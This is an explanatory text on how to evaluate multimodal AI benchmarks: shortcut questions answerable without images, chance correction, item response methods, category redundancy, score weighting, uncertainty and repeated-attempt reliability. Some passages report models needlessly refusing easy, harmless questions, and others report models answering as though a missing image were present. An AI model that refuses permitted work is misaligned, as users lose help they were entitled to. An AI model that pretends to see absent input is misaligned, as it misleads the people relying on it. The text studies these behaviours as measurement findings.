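GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks examined when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that when a model responds as if it had an image, it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. That is possible, but they tested only one model, and the new instruction also asked for a written reason and contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still mentioned an image.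 Whatever the cause, a check that tells the model to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that the model had learned something about those benchmarks in training. Every prompt in the main experiment named the benchmark, so the no-image scores may be higher than they would be with an ordinary user's questions.

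ReXVQA is a large set of questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, released about nine months before the benchmark, and trained it on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers without the images. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This is strong evidence that ReXVQA's questions contain patterns that give away the answers, but it doesn't show that the leading models used those patterns. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, whereas the radiologists had no such practice. A high ReXVQA score is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays, especially if the developer trained the model on ReXVQA.

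### Correcting for chance

Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. To test this claim fairly, an evaluator should first subtract the chance level from the no-image accuracy. The table does this for the three models and three benchmarks for which the study gives exact counts. Asadi and colleagues describe four answer options for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two benchmarks, so the chance levels are 25% and 20%.

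| Benchmark | Model | Without images | Above chance | Gain from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 22.9 | 28.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 24.6 | 18.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 19.6 | 36.4 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 29.2 | 16.7 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 17.9 | 39.9 |
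| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 23.8 | 17.7 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 24.9 | 18.6 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 12.1 | 36.7 |

After the correction, the part of the score that doesn't need images is larger than the gain in five of the nine cases. For Gemini 3 Pro, the claim fails even without the correction on MedXpertQA-MM (37.9 is less than 39.9) and MicroVQA (32.1 is less than 36.7). The counts may come from a different run than the one behind the claim.

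Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 36 points higher with images than without them on all three benchmarks, about twice the gain of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A benchmark can therefore be a reasonable test of vision for one model and a poor one for another.

How to interpret the MMMU-Pro rows depends on how many options each question had. Asadi and colleagues describe 1,730 questions with four options each. Yue and colleagues tested such a version, but it doesn't count toward the official score. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) uses the official score, which averages the ten-option and photographed versions. If the no-image questions also had ten options, chance would be about 13% and GPT-5.1's no-image score would be 35 points above it, more than the 28 points it gains with images. If the no-image test had four options and the scores with images came from the official version, the scores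 would not be comparable, and the true gain would probably be larger than 28 points. A repeat of the check should use the same version of the test with and without images.

A question can be sound even when models score well above chance on it without the image. MedXpertQA-MM, for example, includes questions about diagnosis and treatment, where a doctor would also use the patient's age and symptoms to narrow the possibilities. Such a question may be a fair test of medical judgment but a weak test of vision.

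### Removing the compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing benchmark. Each model first answers every question without the images. The evaluator removes every question that any model got right, then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The evaluator can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and remove the questions it answers correctly.

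| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 428 of 1,730 | 514 of 2,000 | 240 of 1,042 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removes a question after a single correct answer, and some correct answers are luck, so its removal of three-quarters of these questions does not show that three-quarters are faulty. If three models guessed independently among four options, B-Clean would remove 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions in a sound benchmark. The figure would be 49% with five options, and 94% with ten models and four options.

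B-Clean removed the 75.3% of MMMU-Pro questions that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image, but some of those answers were lucky guesses. Assuming four options per question and independent guesses, at least one model would guess correctly on about 58% of the questions that none could answer. About 41% of all questions were then answerable without the image, since 41% plus 58% of the other 59% is about 75%. If all three models always made the same guesses, luck would remove only 25% of the other questions, and about 67% would be answerable. The true share is probably between these figures, which is still a large problem for a benchmark whose developers had already filtered it.

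On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 got 67.1% of the remaining questions right, or about 287, all of which it had got wrong without the image. Lucky guesses can't explain so many changes, so the model was clearly using the images.

On the MicroVQA questions that B-Clean kept, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filtering can cause this, because B-Clean keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so any answer it repeats is wrong. A model that ignored images and always repeated its answers would score zero, even if it had scored 45% on the full benchmark. GPT-5.1's low score therefore suggests that adding the images often didn't change its answers to these questions. Some of the 240 questions may also have wrong answer keys, since the filter would keep such questions more often than sound ones.

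Asadi and colleagues point out that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on both, but the new leads amount to about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to establish which model is better. The loss of GPT-5.1's original eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more meaningful, because it suggests that much of the lead came from questions that didn't require the image.

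The researchers warn that B-Clean scores are relative. Adding another model to the comparison changes the set of questions, so scores from different groups of models are not comparable.

Removing questions from a benchmark also doesn't stop a model from inventing an image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) distinguishes reliance on the text, reliance on regularities in a dataset, and unsupported assumptions about what the image shows. A cleaner benchmark reduces the first two, but the third is a fault in the model and needs a separate test with missing images.

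The need for images also varies greatly between subjects. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions, but the accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten domains. Evaluators should therefore report the no-image result for each category as well as for the whole benchmark.

### Diagnosing single questions

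Removing the image shows whether a model can answer without it, but a model may also be able to answer from the image and answer options without reading the question. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, therefore tested 24 models with the image and the question, with only the image, with only the question, and with neither. The models saw the answer options in all four conditions.

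Their method, M3IRT, builds on item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items from patterns of right and wrong answers. The basic formula is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak test takers. Uebayashi and colleagues split ability into a base level and bonuses for having the image, the question, and both together. They split difficulty the same way, except that each input lowers it.

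Suppose a model has a base ability of 0.2, with bonuses of 0.5 for the image, 1.0 for the question and 1.5 for the combination. An item has a base difficulty of 2.0, which falls by 0.2 with the image, 0.3 with the question and a further 1.5 with both. If a is 1, a simplified version of the method gives these predictions:

| Input | Ability | Difficulty | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
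| Options only | 0.2 | 2.0 | 14% |
| Image and options | 0.7 | 1.8 | 25% |
| Question and options | 1.2 | 1.7 | 38% |
| Everything | 3.2 | 0.0 | 96% |

This question is a good test of combining image and text because it is much less difficult when both are present. For the question about Nebraska's capital, the text alone would account for most of the drop in difficulty. In practice, the software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers.

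M3IRT can also reduce the number of questions needed to test models. Uebayashi and colleagues mixed three benchmarks with an equal number of bad questions, which they made by swapping images or text between items. On SEED-Bench, M3IRT needed only 1% of the mixed set to rank models with a correlation of 0.9 to the original ranking. But the original benchmarks also contain shortcuts, so reproducing their rankings isn't evidence that the selected questions measure vision. Questions with swapped images are probably also easier to detect than natural shortcuts.

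The correlation between M3IRT's estimates and how much crowd workers benefited from having both inputs was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, about 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. The comparison is weak for MMMU and MathVista because the workers answered only 41% and 23% of those questions correctly, even with both inputs.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, collected better human labels. They kept only questions that at least two of three people could answer in full, and chose 1,000 from each of three benchmarks. Five people then answered each question with only the image and options, and five with only the question and options. An input counted as sufficient if at least three of the five were right. This gives four labels:

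- **Redundant:** either input is enough. One question asks for the capital of Wyoming and comes with a map that highlights Wyoming.
- **Textual-dominant:** only the question is enough. People guess that a sidewalk is gray.
- **Visual-dominant:** only the image is enough. The options are kinds of shoes, and the picture shows a man in black boots.
- **Synergistic:** people need both. The question asks for the color of the chair next to the blue couch.

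Zhang and colleagues' own method, SRCoD, uses a similar response model but supplements models' answers with an estimate of how each item's useful information is divided between image and text. It first makes this estimate from the item's content and correct answer. The estimate then guides the response model, more strongly when it is clear than when it is ambiguous. The table shows how often each method chose the same label as people did. "Simple comparison" assigns labels directly from the differences in accuracy between conditions.

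| Method | ScienceQA | MMMU | SEED-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 25.1% | 24.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Simple comparison | 35.3% | 50.3% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| M3IRT | 57.0% | 48.6% | 61.8% | 55.8% |
| SRCoD | 60.7% | 54.8% | 68.5% | 61.3% |

SRCoD is the best of these methods, but its results still differ from human judgments on almost four in ten questions. That is too many for an evaluator to delete questions based on its results alone. It is more useful for choosing which questions a person should inspect first.

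Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels. Some ScienceQA items have only two options, and five people guessing on such an item will produce a correct majority half the time. If people guessed in both conditions, a two-option question that requires both inputs would be labeled "synergistic" only a quarter of the time. With four options, it would get the right label about 80% of the time.

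A test on models left out of the fitting further supports SRCoD. Zhang and colleagues fitted it without answers from one family of models, then tested that family. On questions SRCoD had labeled synergistic, the excluded models scored 11 to 23 points higher with both inputs than with the better single input.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a score depends on the image can merge the labels into two groups: questions that require the image (visual-dominant and synergistic) and questions that don't (redundant and textual-dominant).

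### Running the check

An evaluator can run the whole check with ordinary software and no special statistics:

1. **Test with and without images.** Keep the questions, options, prompt and reasoning settings the same, and leave the name of the benchmark out of the prompt. Run the no-image test a second time with a notice that the image is missing, since the two results can differ.
2. **Count refusals separately.** A model that declines to answer without an image is behaving well, but its low no-image score says little about whether the questions give away their answers. A text-only model that is willing to guess can fill this gap.
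3. **Correct for chance.** Report the no-image accuracy above chance next to the gain from the image, for each category.
4. **Find the questions that need no image.** Ask each question ten times without the image, shuffling the options, and set it aside only if the model is right more than five times.
5. **Report both groups.** Give the accuracy with images on the questions set aside and on the rest, as well as the full score.

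Suppose a hospital has 400 X-ray questions with four options each, and a model scores 80% with images and 42% without. The no-image score is 17 points above chance, and the images add 38 points. Repeated testing without images shows that the model can answer 90 of the questions from the text alone. With images, it gets 86 of those right and 234 (75%) of the other 310. The 75%, which has a standard error of about 2.4 points, is the better measure of how well the model reads X-rays. A single test without images would have excluded about 168 questions, nearly half of them because of lucky guesses.

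The hospital should also change some of the images. If it replaces an X-ray with one that has a different correct answer and the model's answer stays the same, the model probably isn't using the image, even if it answered the original question correctly. The edited pictures in HallusionBench work the same way.

Finally, the hospital should send some requests with no image through the software its staff will use, including requests that state an image is attached. Asadi and colleagues found that models detected a missing image more often in chat apps than through the direct connections that other software uses, so a test in a chat app could miss the problem. The model should report that the image is missing. The hospital can also have its software block any request whose image upload failed.

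## Checking whether the categories differ, and combining the scores

Many published categories rank models in nearly the same order, so an evaluator has to check that the categories measure different things before combining their scores. A small change in the weights used to combine them can put a different model first.

### Why two labels do not prove two abilities

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence of construct validity.

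Different category names don't show that the categories measure different abilities. Suppose a benchmark has one category for reading street signs and another for finding small objects. If models fail both mainly because the system shrinks large photographs, both scores measure how well models cope with low resolution. A single category can also cover several abilities.

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found both problems in benchmarks that are mostly text-only. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, which include biology and economics, rank models almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.95. BigCodeBench has a single label, practical coding, but its tasks separate models in about eight statistically distinguishable ways.

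Psychologists look for close agreement between scores on tests of the same ability, and weaker agreement between scores on tests of different abilities. Both patterns are easy to check once enough models have scores on all the tests.

### A measure of redundancy

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, measure how far a category overlaps with the rest of its benchmark:

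redundancy of a category = sum of its rank correlations with the other categories ÷ number of other categories

Suppose five models have the following ranks in three categories.

| Category | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Spatial relations | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Celebrities | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

For n models without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)). With five models, this simplifies to 1 − (sum ÷ 20). The rankings for counting and spatial relations differ by one place each for models A and B, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. The sum is 14 for counting and celebrities, which gives a correlation of 0.3, and 10 for spatial relations and celebrities, which gives 0.5.

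The redundancy of counting is therefore (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, compared with 0.7 for spatial relations and 0.4 for celebrities. The average for the whole benchmark is a moderate 0.57, even though two of the three categories are near duplicates. Evaluators should therefore look at the pairs as well as the averages.

### Overlap within and between benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues applied this measure to MMBench, using results for more than 100 models. Among the 50 weakest models, most pairs of categories had correlations above 0.6. Among the 50 strongest, the correlations were noticeably lower. Scores for recognizing celebrities correlated least with scores in the other categories, probably because the task depends on knowledge. Scores for judging the emotion of an image correlated strongly with scores for judging the relationship between people.

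Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that a weak model tends to improve at everything together, whereas strong models have the basics and differ in more advanced skills. This is plausible, but chance could produce some of the same pattern. With 125 items and 80% accuracy, the standard error of a category score is about 3.6 points. If the strongest models are only a few points apart, their order will vary by chance between categories, which lowers the correlations.

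Splitting each category into random halves shows how much luck affects the model rankings. If the rankings from two halves of the counting items have a correlation of only 0.7, then a correlation of 0.65 between half the counting items and half the spatial items is close to the highest possible. The two categories would then be hard to tell apart, even though 0.65 looks moderate.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how many items a benchmark needs. They drew random subsets from 18 benchmarks, 100 times for each size, and compared each subset's ranking of models with the full benchmark's ranking. On average, half the items or fewer were enough for a correlation of 0.95. Ranking strong models took more items than ranking weak ones, and RealWorldQA, a benchmark of real-world photographs, needed nearly 80% of its items to rank the strong models.

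Half the items are enough to sort models into rough groups, but not to choose between the top two or check a minimum score. A rank correlation of 0.95 among 50 models still allows a typical shift of four or five places. The subset's items are also part of the full benchmark, which makes the two rankings agree more than rankings from two separate tests would. Zhang and colleagues needed more than 90% of the items to predict the models' actual scores equally well.

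Benchmarks that share a label can also measure different things. The rankings of 37 models on four visual mathematics benchmarks (MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse and DynaMath) agreed only moderately, and MathVista's ranking agreed least with the others. Between 30% and 40% of MathVista's questions are not about visual mathematics but about charts, everyday pictures and the like. When Zhang and colleagues removed the questions about everyday pictures, MathVista's ranking agreed more closely with the other three.

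Low redundancy therefore has at least three possible causes: a distinct ability, irrelevant questions or noise. Someone who wants one test to represent a whole field should choose one whose results agree well with those of the others. A specialized test's results should agree less, but its makers need to show that the difference comes from the ability they meant to test.

### A benchmark built from human tests

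*VisFactor* tests abilities that psychologists had already separated in people. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, adapted 20 subtests from a 1976 collection of cognitive tests. The subtests cover ten abilities and include mentally rotating cards, finding a shape hidden in a pattern, and predicting where the holes will be when a folded and punched sheet of paper is opened. A model usually has to answer several linked questions correctly to get one point, so random guessing scores 2.9%. The best of 39 models, GPT-5.5, scored 55.9%, while university students scored 78.8%.

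Yuan and colleagues then compared VisFactor with 13 other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Correlation with VisFactor | Interpretation by Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles (visual reasoning) | 0.93 | Similar tests agree |
| MMMU-Pro (college-level questions) | 0.81 | VisFactor captures general visual ability |
| VisualSphinx (visual puzzles) | 0.23 | VisFactor adds something new |
| GamiBench (paper folding) | 0.22 | VisFactor adds something new |
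| OCRBench-v2 (reading text) | 0.02 | Different abilities differ |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | −0.49 | Different abilities differ |

The correlations of 0.93 and 0.81 are encouraging, but the argument is too flexible because it counts both high and low correlations with similar tests in VisFactor's favor. GamiBench and one of VisFactor's subtests both involve folding paper, so a correlation of 0.22 could equally suggest that one of the two benchmarks measures folding badly. Predicting which benchmarks should agree before calculating the correlations would have made a stronger case.

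Some of the correlations also come from very few models. If the −0.49 were calculated from ten models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.86 to 0.20. A negative relationship between visual ability and visual mathematics would be surprising, so chance or an unusual selection of models is the more likely explanation.

The subtests themselves give better evidence. Pairs of subtests meant to measure the same ability had an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.49 for pairs meant to measure different abilities. To remove general ability, Yuan and colleagues subtracted each model's average from its scores. The average correlations then fell to 0.23 and −0.06. The −0.06 means little, because this subtraction pushes correlations among 20 subtests toward about −1/19, or −0.05. The 0.23 suggests that some of the human categories also apply to models, although it is based on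 only 14 of the 190 pairs.

One memory subtest correlated with almost nothing because nearly every model had a perfect score. A category that is too easy will look independent of the others, so evaluators should check the spread of scores before treating a low correlation as evidence of a separate ability.

### Robotics and the physical world

Developers of models for robots report results on many tests of pointing, distance and spatial relations. Navasardyan and Davtyan (August 2026) compared 12 of these benchmarks in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*. They used published scores for 51 models and ran the tests themselves to fill in 159 missing scores. The rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.487.

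To find out how much of this came from general capability, they calculated a general score for each model from nine benchmarks that don't test spatial skills, such as MMMU and tests of document reading. They then removed the part of each physical-world score that the general score predicted and correlated what was left. The average correlation, ignoring signs, fell to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 of 66 to 6.

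| Pair of benchmarks | What they test | Original correlation | Without general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | Both: pointing to a place in an image | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | Spatial relations; depth and counting | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | Planning for robots; spatial relations | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| VSI-Bench and BLINK | Space in videos; perception across images | 0.00 | −0.36 |

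The two pointing tests still agree, so they appear to measure the same specific skill. ERQA and EmbSpatial looked closely related only because stronger models score higher on both. The original correlations alone would not have distinguished these two pairs.

Duplicates also distort a combined score. In a plain average of the 12 benchmarks, pointing counts twice. When Navasardyan and Davtyan replaced each of the first two pairs in the table with its average, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places, and MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model made for robots, fell nine.

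They also looked for a smaller set of tests, preferring benchmarks whose scores varied widely across models and could not be predicted from the tests already chosen. By this measure, four benchmarks kept 78.5% of the value of all 12. But a wide spread doesn't guarantee that a benchmark separates models reliably. Scores on RefSpatial-Bench, their first choice, have a standard deviation of 18.1 points across models, but with 200 items the standard error of a typical score is about 3.2 points. CV-Bench, chosen last, has a standard deviation of only 6.1 points, but its 2,638 items reduce the standard error to about 0.75, so it separates models better relative to noise.

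None of the 12 benchmarks measures whether a robot completes a job, so a buyer can't tell from the audit which of the remaining differences matter in a warehouse.

### Does trustworthiness follow capability?

Trustworthiness is worth measuring separately because general capability scores don't fully predict it. In MultiTrust, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that open models were approaching or overtaking proprietary ones on general benchmarks but remained well behind on trustworthiness. They attribute the lead of GPT-4V and Claude 3 to safeguards and alignment work, which general benchmarks don't measure.

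Needless refusal does not track capability in newer models either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy, harmless questions, and only Anthropic's models refused any. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the least accurate of the 18, never did.

The correlation with general capability probably differs between the parts of trustworthiness. MultiTrust's truthfulness score, which includes object recognition, should rise with capability. Refusals and the protection of private facts depend more on what a developer decides to train. An overall trustworthiness score mixes the two kinds, so its correlation with capability would depend on how many tasks of each kind the suite contains. It is better to compare each part with general capability separately, and to remove what general capability explains,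 as Navasardyan and Davtyan did. If a model's truthfulness is well above what its general score predicts, the model has a strength that the general score doesn't measure.

### What correlation across models cannot show

Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on reading text and 30%, 50% and 70% on counting. The correlation is perfect, but it could arise because the third developer had more data and computing power for everything. If the second developer now trains its model on receipts, reading may rise from 60% to 85% while counting stays at 50%. The two abilities were already separate within the model, but this could not be seen from the correlation across models.

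A correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Sha and Zhao compared a mathematics benchmark with MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. The correlation was about 0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 among 188 well-known models. Sha and Zhao attribute much of the reversal to the different mix of model sizes. Someone choosing among similar models could therefore face a trade-off that doesn't show up across the full leaderboard.

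Better statistics don't fully settle whether categories differ. Zhu examined the results of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which cover paid professional work. Zhu found that the four work benchmarks did not form a separate group after accounting for general ability. Zhu also tested whether several underlying ability scores predicted a held-out work benchmark better than a single general score. They did with the simple linear methods that fitted best, but the single score did better with another family of methods. The several scores also predicted the other eight benchmarks better. Zhu concludes that the benchmarks together measure more than one thing, but that professional work is not a separate one.

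Experiments on a single model are more direct. A developer can train a model on one category and see whether its score on the other improves, or blur the images and see whether both scores fall. If training on counting also improves spatial relations in several models, the two categories probably share something. Developers can use benchmark tables to help choose which pairs to test this way.

### How weights decide the winner

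Suppose two models have the following scores, in percent.

| | Perception | Composition | Trustworthiness | Equal weights | Half the weight on trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 80 | 62 | 78 | 74 |
| Model B | 76 | 70 | 85 | 77 | 79 |

With equal weights, A wins by one point. If trustworthiness counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, B wins by five. The models tie when trustworthiness has a weight of about 36%, only three percentage points more than an equal share. A fair evaluator would report that the choice depends on the weight, and give the 36% figure.

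Real rankings can be just as sensitive. Sha and Zhao randomly weighted the six benchmarks of a large text leaderboard 10,000 times, and the top model changed in 38% of the trials. Even with weights close to equal, it changed in 12%. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 in mathematics.

Equal weights also don't give each test equal influence on the ranking. In the physical-world audit, the standard deviation across models is 18 points on RefSpatial-Bench and six on CV-Bench, so scoring one standard deviation above average on RefSpatial-Bench raises a model's combined score three times as much as doing so on CV-Bench. Dividing each test's scores by their standard deviation removes this difference, but then every score depends on which other models are in the comparison.

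### Averages, minimums and profiles

An average lets a strength in one category make up for a weakness in another. This is reasonable if users would accept the trade, such as slightly worse chart reading for much better photograph descriptions. It makes less sense for safety or privacy, because good perception doesn't undo the disclosure of a medical record.

A minimum prevents this kind of exchange. If the buyer requires at least 80% on trustworthiness, model A is excluded whatever its perception score. But a minimum can also separate models that score almost the same, since 79.9% fails and 80.1% passes. Minimums can even exclude every model. If the same buyer also required 80% on perception, B would fail too. The buyer should therefore base each minimum on the harm that errors would cause, before seeing which models it would exclude.

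A profile lists the score for each category separately. This suits a developer, who needs to know that model A is weak on trustworthiness and model B on composition. It is also the safest form for publication, because readers can apply their own weights. But someone still has to choose a model, and a reader with 20 scores may look only at the ones that favor the model they already prefer.

For most purchases, it seems best to use all three methods. The evaluator first removes models that miss a minimum, then ranks the rest by an average with stated weights, and publishes the profile alongside the ranking. Near-duplicate categories should share one weight in the average, but they can keep separate lines in the profile, where the overlap does no harm.

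### How uncertain a score is

For a score p on n items, the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

BabyVision has 388 items, and its best score in January 2026 was close to 50%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 388), or about five percentage points, which gives an interval of roughly 45% to 55%. Halving the margin would take four times as many items. According to the review that Zhu cites, only 16.0% of benchmarks report uncertainty or statistical tests when they compare models.

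The formula also matters when a buyer sets a minimum score. A score of 85% on 200 items has an interval from 80% to 90%, so a model with that score only just meets a minimum of 80%. A cautious buyer would require the lower end of the interval to be above the minimum.

One model may be better than another even if their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose models A and B answer the same 388 items, and 40 are answered correctly only by A and 20 only by B. A leads by 20 items, or 5.2 points. Separate intervals of ±5 points would overlap, but the items that both models got right or both got wrong don't affect the difference. An interval based on the 60 items that only one model got right puts A's lead between about 1.3 and 9.0 points. Evaluators should therefore compare models item by item whenever they can.

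*MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a close result. It has 54 tasks from classic computer vision, such as tracing cell boundaries or marking what changed between two pictures. The model looks at the image and writes a program that draws the answer. The program runs without access to the image, so the model has to interpret the image itself.

| Model | Average over 54 tasks | 95% interval | Average over 8 families |
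|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.2 | 56.3–73.9 | 67.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.2 | 51.3–69.2 | 63.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.2 | 51.3–69.2 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.8 | 30.7–45.2 | 38.1 |

The intervals for the top three models overlap heavily, and Tang and colleagues say the results don't settle the order of those models. The gap to the fourth model is much too large to be due to chance. The last column weights each family of tasks equally, rather than each task. This breaks the tie for second place in Claude's favor, mainly because Claude did much better on page layout, a family with only three tasks.

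The intervals also leave out some uncertainty. They estimate how much the scores would change with a different sample of tasks, but a second run could give different results even on the same tasks. Each model attempted each task only once, and 49 of the 54 tasks have a single input.

The models differ widely in what they are good at, which the average doesn't show. The rankings from any two families agree only weakly, with an average Kendall correlation (another measure of rank agreement) of 0.30. GPT-6.1 Sol leads Gemini by 13 points on restoring damaged or distorted images, while Gemini leads by 20 on grouping pixels into objects. After the main runs, Tang and colleagues also changed the weights within tasks to put more emphasis on exact drawing. Every score fell by 1.8 to 6.0 points, but the ranking stayed the same, which readers can see because the paper reports both versions.

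### Success every time

An average of 95% can describe a model that always fails the same 5% of questions, or one that fails any question now and then. Kelly and colleagues separate these cases by asking each question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is:

pass^4 = (c ÷ 6) × ((c − 1) ÷ 5) × ((c − 2) ÷ 4) × ((c − 3) ÷ 3)

With five right answers out of six, ordinary accuracy is 83%, but pass^4, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right, is 33%. The chance that at least one of the four is right, known as pass@4, is 100%. HumanSightBench uses this more generous kind of rule, requiring one success in three attempts.

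The questions come in families of four close variants, which may differ, for instance, in the objects to count. The strictest score, family pass^4, multiplies the four variants' pass^4 values, so it estimates the chance that a model gets 16 answers right, four for each variant. If a model answers three variants correctly in all six runs and the fourth in five of six, its score for the family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33, or 33%.

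| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question, all right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one attempt but 80.5% to 92.4% on the strictest measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one attempt and by 29.4 points on all 16 attempts. Refusals account for 4.4 points of the 29.4-point gap.

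The scores also show whether trying again would help. GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one of four attempts right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%, so its attempts at a question almost always all succeed or all fail. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures are 83.6% and 52.6%. Asking Flash-Lite several times and taking the most common answer could fix many of its errors, but doing the same with Astra would fix few.

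The models were less reliable on questions with images. On the strictest measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% for text-only families and 64% to 89% for families with images. The drop was 8.0 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.4 for Claude Fable 5.1, which ranked below those nine. The two sets contain different questions, so the images may not explain the whole drop. But when Kelly and colleagues tested a larger pool of candidates, people found the visual questions easier than the mathematical ones. A model judge also attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort added 42.4 points on mathematics and rule-following but only 3.1 on vision.

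These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. There is also no human score for 16 answers in a row. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, a lower score than the best models achieved.

A buyer should choose the measure that fits the job. Accuracy on one attempt is enough for someone who checks every answer, but a system that runs unattended needs to succeed repeatedly. Establishing high reliability takes many trials. Even 300 successes in a row are barely enough to rule out a true success rate below 99%, because a model with a 99% rate would produce such a run about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).
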